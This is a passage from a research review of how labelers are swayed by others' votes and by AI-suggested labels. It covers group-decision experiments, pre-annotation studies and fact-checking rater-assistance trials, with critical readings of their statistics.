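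Rothmund and colleagues also told half the students that one applicant was demonstrably better, and the other half that the choice was a matter of taste. Students who believed there was a right answer judged the new facts more evenly if they knew nothing about the others' preferences, but this belief made no significant difference among students who knew those preferences. The instruction only weakly affected what students believed, and it did not change how often they chose correctly. A reminder that "this item has a correct answer" therefore seems unlikely to protect labelers who can already see the votes.

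### Disclosure time in software teams

The experiments above compared people who learned others' preferences with people who didn't. A team designing a labeling tool also has to decide how many people should answer before anyone sees the results. Stettinger, Felfernig and colleagues (2015) varied this number in *Counteracting Anchoring Effects in Group Decision Making*.

In a study at Graz University of Technology, 229 computer science students worked in 45 teams of five or six. Each team had to build an online game and choose five of ten optional features for it. Members rated each feature for risk, effort and profit in a program called Choicla, which combined the ratings into a score and provided a discussion forum. The program showed members' individual preferences to the whole team after one, two, three or all of them had answered. Each of these four conditions had 10 to 12 teams.

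The earlier the disclosure, the more alike the ratings were. The standard deviation of ratings rose steadily from the teams with the earliest disclosure to those with the latest, and the difference between disclosure after one answer and later disclosure was statistically significant. Teams with later disclosure also wrote more comments in the forum. After the decision, members answered four questions on a scale from 1 to 5:

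| Average answer | After one | After two | After three | After all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the decision | 2.87 | 3.01 | 3.31 | 3.73 |
| Quality of decision support | 1.75 | 2.20 | 2.83 | 3.72 |
| How easy the decision was to understand | 3.44 | 3.54 | 3.79 | 4.04 |
| How well it took their own preferences into account | 3.02 | 3.55 | 3.91 | 4.16 |

Stettinger and colleagues concluded that showing ratings early causes anchoring and that it is best to wait until everyone has answered. The smaller spread is consistent with anchoring, but people learning from each other would also make the ratings more alike. If the first person to answer knew from building a similar game that global high scores were hard to program, the others would have had good reason to raise their estimates of the effort. To separate anchoring from learning, the researchers would have needed to plant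 misleading ratings or compare the estimates with the work each feature eventually took.

The extra comments are encouraging, especially because Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt concluded in *Process gains in group decision making* (2011) that groups fail at hidden profiles mainly because they exchange too little information, not because they favor facts that everyone knows. But a count of comments doesn't show what they said, and some students may have been asking for each other's ratings because the program had not shown them yet.

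Satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether a team chose well. Schulz-Hardt noted in Forschung & Lehre (2012), a German magazine for academics, that people who brainstorm in groups think they have been far more productive than people who brainstorm alone, when they have actually been less productive. The students in Graz may have liked the late-disclosure version because it let everyone speak before being influenced, which is a real advantage but doesn't mean they chose better features.

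The number of participants makes the results look more certain than they are. Members of each team rated the same decision, so one bad argument could have lowered five or six answers at once. The comparison between the earliest and latest disclosure is effectively between 12 teams and 11. Stettinger and colleagues report ordinary t-tests and don't describe any adjustment for this grouping by team.

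Some of the published figures also can't be right. The largest possible standard deviation on a scale from 1 to 5 occurs when everyone answers either 1 or 5, and it depends on the mean:

largest standard deviation = √((mean - 1) × (5 - mean))

For decision support, which has a mean of 1.75, this limit is about 1.56, but the paper reports a standard deviation of 1.77. Two more of its standard deviations exceed their limits, both for teams for which explaining the decision was optional. The paper reports 1.94 where the limit is about 1.46, and 1.82 where it is about 1.74.

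The reported averages are also inconsistent. The program required about half the teams to explain their final decision in writing. Among the teams with the latest disclosure, satisfaction averaged 4.93 in the six that had to explain and 3.22 in the five that didn't. The average for all eleven should be about 4.15, but the paper gives 3.73. Uneven response rates could account for this only if far fewer members of the explaining teams than of the other teams had filled in the questionnaire.

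The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Average answers rose at every step for all four questions, in teams that had to explain and in those that didn't. One or two misprinted numbers would not produce that pattern. But this is a single study of students at one university, so the exact gain in satisfaction is best left out of any estimate of the benefit of late disclosure.

### A large trial in peer review

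In *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023) looked for a similar effect among experts making real decisions and found none. They ran the trial at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning, where three or four reviewers usually judge each paper. Reviewers first submit independent reviews with a score from 1 to 6. After the paper's authors reply, the reviewers read one another's reviews and discuss the paper online without seeing one another's names.

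The trial covered 1,544 borderline papers and 2,797 reviewers. For about half the papers, the organizers asked the most favorable reviewer to open the discussion and then the most critical one to contribute. For the rest, they reversed the order. Because they asked both reviewers in each case, roughly the same people took part, and the main difference was who spoke first.

The requests strongly affected who spoke first. The most favorable reviewer opened 53 percent of discussions in the first group of papers and 9 percent in the second. The opening reviewer's initial score averaged 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second. If the first speaker had swayed the rest, the conference should have accepted a larger share of the first group. Instead it accepted 21 percent of the first group and 25 percent of the second, a small difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.104).

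The result is fairly precise, with a 95 percent interval for the difference that runs from 8 percentage points in favor of the second group to 1 point in favor of the first. Since the requests changed which side opened the discussion for only about 44 percent of papers, the 1-point limit corresponds to roughly 2 points for those papers. The article has a small inconsistency that does not affect the acceptance rates. Its text gives 4.13 as the final average score of the opening reviewers in the first group, but its table shows their scores falling by 0.10 from 4.03, which would make it 3.93.

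Reviewers did influence one another. The spread of scores for each paper shrank by about the same amount in both groups, while the average score barely changed. The opening reviewers moved toward the average of the initial scores, and the other reviewers' changes offset theirs.

This kind of agreement can be misleading. In a 2020 preprint with the same title, Stelmakh and colleagues describe a study by Hofer and colleagues in which pairs of reviewers assessed the quality of medical care. Discussion increased agreement within pairs but not between them. If discussion had helped the reviewers find the right answer, agreement between pairs should have increased too.

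The trial doesn't show that early disclosure is harmless, because every reviewer had written an independent review before seeing anyone else's. In Stettinger and colleagues' terms, all the papers had disclosure "after all". The trial only tested whether it matters who speaks first after that. The preprint suggests two reasons why it might not. Reviewing is analytical work, which may leave less room for snap judgments, and reviewers may be anchored to their own first opinions. The second reason fits Deutsch and Gerard's finding that people who wrote down an answer first were much less likely to follow a wrong majority. But every paper in the trial had independent reviews, so the trial can't show that writing them protected reviewers from the first speaker's influence.

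Earlier studies had reached a different conclusion. In one of them, the first solution proposed to a group predicted its decision better than the opinions members had recorded beforehand. But people who choose to speak first may be the most energetic or persuasive, and might have persuaded the group whenever they spoke. Stelmakh and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the order at random, so their result is stronger evidence about the effect of order. However, the preprint also cites a randomized study by Teplitskiy and colleagues, which found that social influence strongly affected expert reviewers' evaluations.

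### Which labeling tasks resemble hidden profiles

Labelers who compare the same two answers have the same text, so none of the evidence is strictly private, but they differ in how much of it they notice. Suppose three labelers can all see at a glance that answer B is clumsily written and lacks a summary. Answer A reads well but contains a bug, an invented citation and an arithmetic mistake. One labeler runs the code, another looks up the citation and the third checks the sums. Each finds one fault in A and two in B, so all three vote for A, although A has more faults and they are more serious.

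Labelers are most likely to find different evidence when they judge long answers, computer programs or factual claims that need checking. The annotators for Skywork-Reward-V2 used search engines and had models run code, so two people given the same pair could easily have found different evidence. A labeler who sees only another's vote doesn't learn what evidence it was based on.

Showing that vote early could do more damage in labeling than in the experiments. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt gave participants the missing facts on paper, but a labeler has to look for the bug and may not bother if two people have already picked A. The bug would then never reach the discussion. This is an inference from the laboratory results, since those experiments measured attention to information from other people, not the effort people put into finding it themselves.

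Whether labelers expect to talk to one another may also matter. *Combined Effects of Knowledge About Others' Opinions and Anticipation of Group Discussion*, a 2008 study, found that learning others' opinions affected how one-sidedly people searched for information, but the effect depended on whether they expected to interact with those people. Rothmund and colleagues told all their students that a discussion would follow. Labelers who work alone and never meet might therefore respond differently from a small team that settles difficult pairs on a weekly call.

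Even when team members talk and nobody is trying to avoid conflict, they may favor facts that support their existing preferences. In three studies of pairs, Mojzisch and colleagues found evidence that people think better of a partner who mentions facts supporting their own preference, because they consider those facts more important and accurate. The partner then gets more positive feedback and brings up more such facts. If a team already knows that everyone chose A, the labeler who reports the invented citation may seem less competent than the one who praises A's clear headings.

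Hiding the votes would not correct the label in the example above, because all three labelers choose A on their own. They also have to share what they found, and it helps if they record their findings as well as their votes, as the peer reviewers did. The later discussion of joint feedback covers the best time to share them.

Seeing a colleague's vote early is unlikely to make labelers miss much evidence in a quick judgment of taste, because there is little evidence to miss. If labelers are choosing which of two four-line birthday verses they like better, each can read both in full within seconds. They may disagree about which is funnier, but none of them has a fact that would settle the matter for the others. The colleague's vote could still anchor their choice or make them reluctant to disagree.

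## Labels suggested by a model

A model can suggest a label for every item in a dataset before any person has seen it. In the usual workflow, called pre-annotation, a labeler then accepts or corrects each suggestion. Label Studio works this way when it copies a model's predictions into new annotations. Annotators for Skywork-Reward-V2 worked in a similar way, with "correct" and "incorrect" marks shown to them. Most research on pre-annotation covers tasks such as marking up grammar, sorting tweets and checking figures, rather than choosing between two AI outputs.

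Labelers who review suggestions can make two kinds of mistake. They can change a right suggestion (overcorrection) or accept a wrong one (undercorrection). When there are only two options, rejecting a wrong suggestion always gives the right answer, so the accuracy of the final labels is

accuracy = a × (1 - o) + (1 - a) × (1 - u)

Suppose a model's suggestions are right 90 percent of the time, and a labeler changes 2 percent of the right ones and accepts 40 percent of the wrong ones. The final labels are then about 94 percent accurate. If the labeler would have been right 85 percent of the time alone, the suggestions helped. But about 4 of the 6 errors left in every 100 labels are wrong suggestions that the labeler accepted, and other labelers who review the same suggestions may well miss them too.

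Over-reliance means accepting a wrong suggestion when the labeler would have done better alone. Undercorrection can happen without over-reliance, because on a hard item the labeler might have made the same mistake without help. Researchers can tell whether over-reliance is the cause only if comparable labelers do the task without suggestions.

### Early studies of grammar labeling

Pre-annotation, in which people correct a program's labels, became standard in language research after the Penn Treebank, a large collection of English text with grammatical labels. Its builders reported in 1993 that labeling parts of speech by hand took twice as long as correcting the program's labels. Correcting also raised agreement between annotators from 92.8 to 96.5 percent and reduced errors.

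In *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, Fort and Sagot (2010) had two annotators label the parts of speech in 50 sentences by hand, then later label them again by correcting a program's output. A program with 96.4 percent accuracy labeled half the sentences, and one with 81.6 percent accuracy labeled the other half. The weaker annotator's accuracy rose from 94.1 to 97.1 percent with the better program. The stronger annotator stayed at about 98 percent with the better program but fell from 98.1 to 95.8 percent with the worse one, making mistakes so obvious that Fort and Sagot attributed them to a lapse in concentration.

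The stronger annotator's errors also changed in kind, from scattered mistakes when working by hand to repeatedly labeling past participles as adjectives when using the good program, a mistake the program often made. Both annotators said they had concentrated more without suggestions, though they also felt that they might overlook more that way. Suggestions cut the time per ten sentences from about 7.5 and 11.5 minutes to about 2.5 minutes for each annotator. With two people and so few sentences, the exact accuracies mean little, but the shift from random to repeated errors is what the anchoring formula would predict.

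Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, ran a better-controlled experiment. Five MIT students with months of training labeled 360 sentences by learners of English. For each sentence, one student wrote the labels from scratch and a second reviewed them. A third reviewed labels from a program called Turbo, and a fourth reviewed labels from a program called RBG. The reviewers did not know whether the labels came from a person or a program. They had to mark their approval of every word, so they couldn't accept labels by skipping over them.

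This produced three versions of the "truth" for the same sentences. Berzak and colleagues scored both programs against each version, counting the share of words for which the program had found the right grammatical link and given it the right name:

| Labels used as the truth | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person, then reviewed | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo's output, reviewed | 89.2 | 84.9 |
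| RBG's output, reviewed | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The two programs were equally good by the first measure. But a developer using the reviewed Turbo labels would have concluded that Turbo was better by more than four points, and one using the reviewed RBG labels would have concluded the opposite. Each program also scored higher on the other's reviewed labels than on the human labels, because the two programs shared some tendencies.

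The fifth student compared the three versions wherever they differed, without knowing their sources, and preferred the human-based label in 57 to 64 percent of cases. This rose to 74 to 85 percent where a reviewer had approved a label that only one program proposed, and fell to 52 to 58 percent where both programs had proposed the same label. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest that people review labels on which several programs agree and write the rest from scratch. Some of the difference in quality may come from an extra person, however, because two people worked on the human-based labels and only one reviewed the program-based labels. The extra person can't explain why each program did best on its own reviewed output, since both of those sets had a single reviewer.

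### Suggestions for sorting tweets

Inexperienced labelers may gain more from suggestions, because they have more to learn. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), Beck, Lee and colleagues asked 21 students to label tweets as supporting government measures against the pandemic, rejecting them, mentioning them neutrally or having nothing to do with them. Seven students worked without suggestions. Seven saw suggestions from a model that the researchers had trained on 200 tweets labeled by experts. The last seven saw suggestions from the same model, which also learned from each student's own labels during the second half of the work.

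The researchers mixed in 60 tweets that experts had labeled. Students without suggestions labeled 71 percent of these correctly, compared with 91 percent for those with the fixed model and 83 percent for those with the updating one. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement within the groups was 0.48 without suggestions, 0.78 with the fixed model and 0.65 with the updating one. Agreement among the experts was only 0.54 on the full set of 200 tweets.

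The 60 test tweets were among the 200 that the researchers had used to train the model, so 97 percent of the fixed model's suggestions on them were right. A student who accepted every suggestion would have done better than the group's 91 percent. On tweets held back from its training, the model was right 68 percent of the time. The test therefore shows that people benefit from nearly perfect suggestions, but gives little evidence of how they handle poor ones.

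Beck, Lee and colleagues also argued that the students had remained critical, because they accepted about 70 percent of suggestions in both halves of the work. Students did reject many obvious mistakes. For example, the model tended to label any tweet containing the word "measures" as relevant, including one about Naomi Campbell wearing a protective suit on a trip, and students often changed such labels to "unrelated". The steady acceptance rate suggests that students did not come to trust the model more over 200 tweets, but the suggestions could have influenced them equally throughout. The researchers also removed one student who had accepted nearly every suggestion and spent less than a second on each tweet, so the results leave out the clearest case of uncritical acceptance.

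### GPT-4's suggestions for interpreting conversations

The effect of a language model's suggestions is clearest in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* by Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025). In the paper's experiment, 410 crowdworkers made more than 7,000 annotations of quotes from community discussions. The main part used 200 quotes from conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. Labelers chose from 20 themes, such as the influence of family and friends or mistrust of the vaccine, and could pick several for one quote. Five people labeled each quote in each condition, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

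One group saw no suggestions. The others saw GPT-4's labels in one of three forms: a list headed "Suggested tags" below the quote, the same list with a note that the tags came from AI, or colored highlights on the answer form itself. A further group saw a list from another model, Llama 3.1 70B. Schroeder and colleagues then calculated what share of the model's labels the people had also chosen:

| What labelers saw | Chosen by at least 3 of 5 | Chosen by at least 4 of 5 | Chosen by all 5 |
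|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (compared with GPT-4's labels) | 40% | 24% | 8% |
| GPT-4's labels, in any of the three forms | 81-87% | 56-65% | 28-38% |
| Llama's labels, as a list | 65% | 53% | 30% |

The 38 percent figure for unanimous choices comes from the highlighted labels. It covers only themes that the model suggested, so it doesn't measure how often people added their own.

A majority vote makes the change look larger than it was for individual labelers. If all of GPT-4's labels had been equally plausible and people had chosen independently, each person's chance of choosing one would have had to rise from about 45 percent to about 70 percent. That is a shift of roughly 1 in log-odds, the same as in the earlier example of five labelers and an anchor. The real labels varied in plausibility, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that a panel can accept most of a model's suggestions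 without any member copying them all.

Labelers took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per quote compared with 54 seconds without them. At least some of the extra time probably went on an additional question that asked them to rate how helpful the suggestions were. People with suggestions felt more confident in their answers and thought they understood the community's concerns better. They did no better or worse on two check questions, but these used quotes on which almost everyone had agreed in a pilot study, so they could catch people who weren't reading but couldn't show whether people had stopped thinking hard about the difficult quotes.

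### How assisted labels raised the model's score

Schroeder and colleagues next used the labels to grade GPT-4, as a developer might. They calculated an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the model's labels that match the truth, and recall is the share of the true labels that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose people assign a theme to 20 quotes and the model assigns it to 30, with 10 in common. Precision is 10/30, recall is 10/20, and F1 is 0.40. If people instead see the model's labels first and assign the theme to 28 quotes, 25 of which are among the model's 30, F1 rises to 0.86, although the model's labels are the same.

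GPT-4's average score across the 20 themes was 0.47 when it was scored against labels from people who worked unaided, and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. For the theme of trust and relationships with community organizations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. A developer who had only the assisted labels might decide that the model could label without people.

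The suggestions also changed what the conversations seemed to be about. Unaided majorities found only 4 quotes in which people based their health decisions on data, the fewest for any of the three personal motives in the scheme. Majorities who saw GPT-4's list found 19, which tied this motive for second place. The published F1 scores for this theme imply that GPT-4 had suggested it for about 18 quotes, including all 4 that the unaided majorities chose and 15 of the 19 that the assisted majorities chose. An appendix table gives GPT-4's count as 12, but the assisted score could then have been no higher than 0.77, and the paper reports 0.81. The two models' counts seem to be swapped in the table.

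### Whether the suggestions improved the labels

GPT-4 may have been right about the other quotes, and unaided people may have missed them. Someone checking 20 themes against every quote will easily overlook a few. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) found this pattern when people labeled more than 10,000 items for what the text revealed about its speaker. When annotators reviewed items on which they and a model had disagreed, they found that their original labels were nearly always correct but often covered only about half of what applied. In one item, an Italian speaker said that something "doesn't look vegetarian", a clue that the model caught and people missed.

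Random mistakes by people also make a model look worse than it is. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), models agreed more with the majority of three human coders than with individual coders, by 0.08 on a standard scale of agreement. Voting removes some individual error, so part of the disagreement between models and single coders must come from the coders' mistakes. But Schroeder and colleagues used majorities of five in both conditions, so voting can't explain the rise from 0.47 to 0.79.

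The experiment cannot show how much of that rise was improvement, because it had no expert labels to serve as an independent standard. Schroeder and colleagues also say that experts might respond differently from crowdworkers. It would help to compare the labels of people who saw GPT-4's suggestions with those of people who saw Llama's. If the suggestions drew attention to themes that were really there, both groups should have chosen similar labels. If people copied the suggestions, their labels should have differed wherever the models' labels did. The published scores fit either possibility, because the two models matched each other with an F1 of 0.62, and a single set of labels lying between them could match both at 0.79.

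The assisted labels are a poor way to grade GPT-4, even if they are better than unaided ones. When people accept one of GPT-4's mistakes, the mistake is scored as correct. Unaided labels have errors too, and may mark GPT-4 wrong when it detects something people missed. Its true performance could lie anywhere between the two scores or even outside them. A developer who wanted to use suggestions and still grade the model fairly would need a separate set of items that people had labeled without seeing its answers.

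### Later studies and expert labelers

The closest thing to a replication is *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* by Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026). The same people labeled one set of social media comments about housing costs without help, then a second set with a language model's suggestions. Agreement was much higher on the second set, and the mix of labels changed significantly. The model's own labels showed no similar change between the sets, so a difference in the opinions they contained is unlikely to explain the result. Practice could still have raised agreement, because everyone worked without suggestions first.

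Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, avoided that problem by varying the order. Eighteen people marked events in surveillance-style videos and decided whether each was normal or abnormal, half the time with a model's suggestions. They worked 23 percent faster with suggestions and were more consistent with one another, but the variety of their labels changed only slightly. The suggestions seem to have helped mainly with marking where an event began and ended, which is tedious by hand and matters less than what the event means. People matched the group's consensus equally well with and without suggestions, but Gutiérrez and colleagues warn against reading much into this, since each person's answers were part of the consensus.

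A smaller test had a similar result. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's emotion labels for 40 pieces of text and agreed with the model, and with each other, 70 to 80 percent of the time. When they labeled without seeing the model's answers, agreement fell only slightly, and the work took about 50 percent longer. If the model's labels had strongly influenced them, agreement should have fallen further. Two annotators are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that the large shift in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment may depend on its long list of overlapping themes.

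Time savings vary just as widely. *AnnoABSA* (2026) reports that suggestions cut the time per example from 35 to 24 seconds in a test with eight paired comparisons, and cites savings of 36 percent for labeling X-ray images and 73 percent for labeling propaganda in tweets. Suggestions save the most time when a label is slow to write or draw but quick to check. Choosing between two AI answers takes one click, and nearly all the work is reading them, so a suggestion can save a preference labeler much time only if the labeler reads less.

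There is still little evidence on experts. Berzak and colleagues' experiment with trained students shows that skill doesn't always remove the influence of suggestions. There seems to be no experiment like Schroeder and colleagues' with experts, a group without suggestions and an independent standard of truth.

### Checking emissions figures

Tasks with definite answers make it easier to see which mistakes people accept. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 crowdworkers ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted. Participants had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had in fact chosen the figures themselves, which let them decide exactly where the errors would be. They also randomly varied three conditions:

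- Half the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and half did not.
- The first three figures were either all right or all wrong.
- Half the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10 percent.

The results come from the last seven tables, four with wrong figures and three with right ones. People who had to supply a correction accepted more wrong figures, as the researchers had predicted, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, 68 percent compared with 66 percent, but a statistical model that adjusted for other factors found no difference.

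Requiring corrections made people more likely to accept the model's errors, but it did not make the labels worse overall. The abstract emphasizes the accepted errors and says that the requirement "reduced human engagement." However, someone who has to find the right figure may look at the table again and realize that the suggested one was right. Whether the requirement is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong and whether accepting a wrong suggestion does more damage than rejecting a right one.

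Early errors did not clearly change how people handled the later tables. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may already have held firm views about AI, or that they judged each table on its own. Some may also never have noticed the early errors, and so had no reason to become more careful. The bonus made no meaningful difference either. It was small, and only one in ten people could expect to receive it.

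The kind of error mattered far more than any of these conditions. Participants caught 82 percent of spelling errors, such as a wrong digit, and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, even though the rules were on the screen throughout. In one table, the suggested figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the accounting method. Most participants rejected it, and only 21 percent gave the right answer.

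This last result suggests that many participants lacked the knowledge to judge the AI and were not simply deferring to it. The experiment had no group without suggestions, so we can't tell how many of the accepted errors came from over-reliance and how many participants would have made anyway. A participant who always answered "incorrect" would have scored 57 percent, not far below the actual average. Preference labelers face a similar problem when one answer contains a subtle legal or mathematical mistake. If they lack the relevant knowledge, having them review a model's verdict adds little protection.

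### Attitudes to AI

Beck and colleagues had survey answers from 1,230 participants, who were asked six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation a week before the task. Those with more favorable attitudes were less accurate, mainly because they accepted more wrong figures. The link remained after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task, and they describe attitudes as the strongest predictor of performance. The more than 1,500 participants who hadn't taken the survey performed much like the people who favored AI, which suggests that an ordinary crowdworker may be fairly trusting of AI.

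The skeptics' advantage in this experiment partly reflects the large number of wrong figures, so hiring skeptics may help a project less if its model is usually right. Skeptics also rejected more right figures, which lowers accuracy more when most suggestions are right. Suppose a skeptic makes the wrong decision on 30 percent of both right and wrong suggestions, while a more trusting person does so on 20 percent of right suggestions and 45 percent of wrong ones. With three right suggestions in seven, as in the experiment, the skeptic is 70 percent accurate and the trusting person 66 percent. If the model is right 90 percent of the time, the skeptic is still 70 percent accurate, but the trusting person is 77.5 percent accurate.

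The researchers also measured attitudes without changing them, so something else about the skeptics, such as greater knowledge of how AI systems fail, could explain their accuracy. Beck and colleagues recommend a varied group of labelers, which seems safer than selecting for one attitude.

### Anchoring, saved effort and trust

People could accept a model's suggestion because it anchors their judgment, because accepting is less work, or because they trust the model. Hiding the suggestion until the labeler has answered would address anchoring, making both answers equally easy to give would address effort, and telling labelers how accurate the model is might address misplaced trust.

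Trust in AI can't fully explain why labelers follow a model's suggestions. Berzak and colleagues' reviewers didn't know whether a program or a person had produced the labels, yet their corrections still favored whichever program had produced them. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, overlap was between 81 and 87 percent whether or not the list mentioned AI, although some people may have guessed the tags' source. Attitudes toward AI did predict who missed errors in the emissions tables, so trust probably affects how far a person follows a suggestion.

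The effort of entering an answer also can't fully explain why labelers accept a model's suggestions. When GPT-4's tags appeared as a list, labelers still had to select each one on the form, so ignoring a tag was at least as easy as accepting it, yet they accepted most of them. Mental effort may still contribute, because agreeing with a plausible tag takes less thought than searching 20 themes for a better one. Only the emissions experiment varied effort directly, and requiring a correction had a modest effect.

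Anchoring remains a likely cause, but these studies can't cleanly separate it from learning. GPT-4's tags were often sensible, and a labeler who had misunderstood a theme could reasonably have learned from them. The comparison between Turbo and RBG comes closest to separating the two effects. Both programs were equally accurate, and their outputs were randomly assigned to students, so neither program's suggestions deserved more weight. The final labels still shifted toward the suggestions each student saw.

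In preference labeling, clicking A normally takes no more effort than clicking B, even if the model has suggested A. Rejecting the suggestion takes more effort if the software fills it in beforehand, or asks for a written reason only when the labeler disagrees. The emissions experiment suggests that people would then disagree less often, including on some items where the model is wrong. Beck and colleagues propose having some people judge the suggestions and others do the extra work that a rejection requires.

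## Which parts of a model's output sway labelers most

A model's output often includes more than a suggested label. Labelers may also see the web pages the model searched, quotations from them, an argument for the verdict and a confidence score. Most evidence on which parts help labelers and which mislead them comes from fact-checking, where researchers know the right answers. The closest test on preference labels used a simple driving game.

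### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

Overall accuracy can hide labelers' over-reliance on a model. Suppose a model is right on 60 of 100 items. Working alone, labelers correctly judge 45 of those 60 and 24 of the 40 that the model gets wrong. After seeing the model's verdicts, they correctly judge 54 of the 60 and 15 of the 40. Their accuracy is 69 percent both times, but with the verdicts they miss most of the model's mistakes (25 of 40), where the developer most needs their judgment.

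Researchers score labelers separately on items the model gets right and items it gets wrong. Mistakes on items the model gets right suggest under-reliance. Labelers are over-relying on the model if they do worse than unassisted labelers on items it gets wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews such measures and defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

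If labelers answer before seeing the advice, researchers can also classify each decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives names to the four possible outcomes when the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right:

| First answer | Advice | Labeler keeps the first answer | Labeler switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

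Two ratios summarize the table. Relative self-reliance is the share of correct first answers that labelers keep when the advice is wrong. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that they change when the advice is right. A labeler who always follows the advice scores 0 on the first ratio and 1 on the second, so researchers need both. When the first answer and the advice agree, researchers can't tell whether the labeler relied on the advice.

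People tend to over-rely on advice less when they have to decide before seeing it. Experiments that use these ratios collect a first answer, so they may understate over-reliance in ordinary pre-annotation.

### The DeepMind rater-assistance experiments

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind varied which parts of an assistant's output labelers could see (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). The labelers were recruited online and judged whether single sentences from Gemini's responses were accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had already rated each sentence, and their majority vote served as the right answer.

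The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained to check facts. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, and took the most common verdict. The confidence score was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict.

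Over all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7 percent of the time and the majority of unassisted labelers 80.6 percent. On the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62 percent or lower, however, it was right only 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for the labelers' majority. Using the majority's labels for these sentences and the assistant's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

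The team then tested whether the assistant could still help people on the 280 sentences, even though it was worse at them than people were. It assigned ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, to different displays. One group had no help. Eight saw different selections from the assistant's output, and one saw two opposed outputs. The most informative results are these, with accuracy averaged over individual labelers:

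| What labelers saw | All 280 sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure is calculated from the other two in its row. The unassisted score is 69.3 percent in a chart caption but 67.3 percent in the paper's statistical appendix, and only 67.3 percent fits the scores for the two kinds of sentence.

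Quoted evidence was the only display that helped labelers when the assistant was right without detectably hurting them when it was wrong. Search results alone made almost no difference, with an overall score of 68.7 percent, so selecting quotations seems to have mattered. Labelers who saw only search results also took the longest, probably because they had the most to read.

Showing labelers the assistant's reasoning and verdicts together helped them more than showing them evidence when the assistant was right, but the harm when it was wrong canceled most of the gain. On the log-odds scale used earlier for anchors, seeing reasoning and verdicts moved labelers toward the assistant's verdict by about 0.9 when it was right and about 0.7 when it was wrong. They followed good and bad verdicts almost equally, much as they would follow an anchor. Evidence moved labelers toward the truth in both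 cases, although the effect when the assistant was wrong was small enough to be chance.

Over-reliance was also significant when labelers saw only a verdict and a confidence score. It was not significant for a verdict alone or for reasoning without verdicts, but some of these results came close, with a p-value as low as about 0.054. These results therefore don't show that a verdict alone is safe or that adding a confidence score makes it dangerous. Removing the verdict but keeping the reasoning hides little, because a sentence such as "multiple sources confirm this" reveals the verdict.

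The overall benefit of showing evidence is less certain than the table suggests. The p-value was 0.023, but evidence was the best of nine displays that the team compared with no help, apparently without adjusting for multiple comparisons. The gain on sentences that the assistant got right has stronger support (p = 0.009).

### Two opposed arguments

The ninth assisted group saw one output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was inaccurate. This resembles debate, a proposed method for supervising advanced AI in which two models argue opposite sides and a person judges. These labelers showed no over-reliance, since they did no worse than unassisted labelers when the assistant was wrong. But they also did no better when it was right. Their overall score of 64.9 percent was the lowest of the ten groups, though not significantly below the unassisted group's.

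Jain and colleagues suggest that labelers may have ignored the arguments. The display had twice as much text as the next longest display, and the team had not trained the assistant to argue for both sides. The result is therefore a poor guide to how well a debate between capable, specially trained models would work.

### Why warnings did not prevent over-reliance

Labelers who used the assistant all received several warnings, but they still followed many of its wrong verdicts. The tutorial explained that the assistant was still learning and could make mistakes. On screen, its output appeared in a box marked experimental, with a note that the information could be misleading, and the verdicts carried the words "could be incorrect".

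No group saw the assistant without warnings, so we can't tell whether the warnings reduced over-reliance, but they clearly did not eliminate it. One likely reason is that the same warnings appeared on every sentence, which gave labelers a reason to trust the assistant less in general but no way to tell which verdicts were wrong. A labeler who discounts every verdict equally avoids some mistakes but also loses some of the assistant's help.

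The confidence score varied between sentences, but on these 280 it never exceeded 62 percent, which was close to the assistant's real accuracy. When the assistant was wrong, labelers who saw this low score beside its verdict were still less accurate than labelers with no help. Anchoring could explain this, since it can persist even when people know a source is unreliable.

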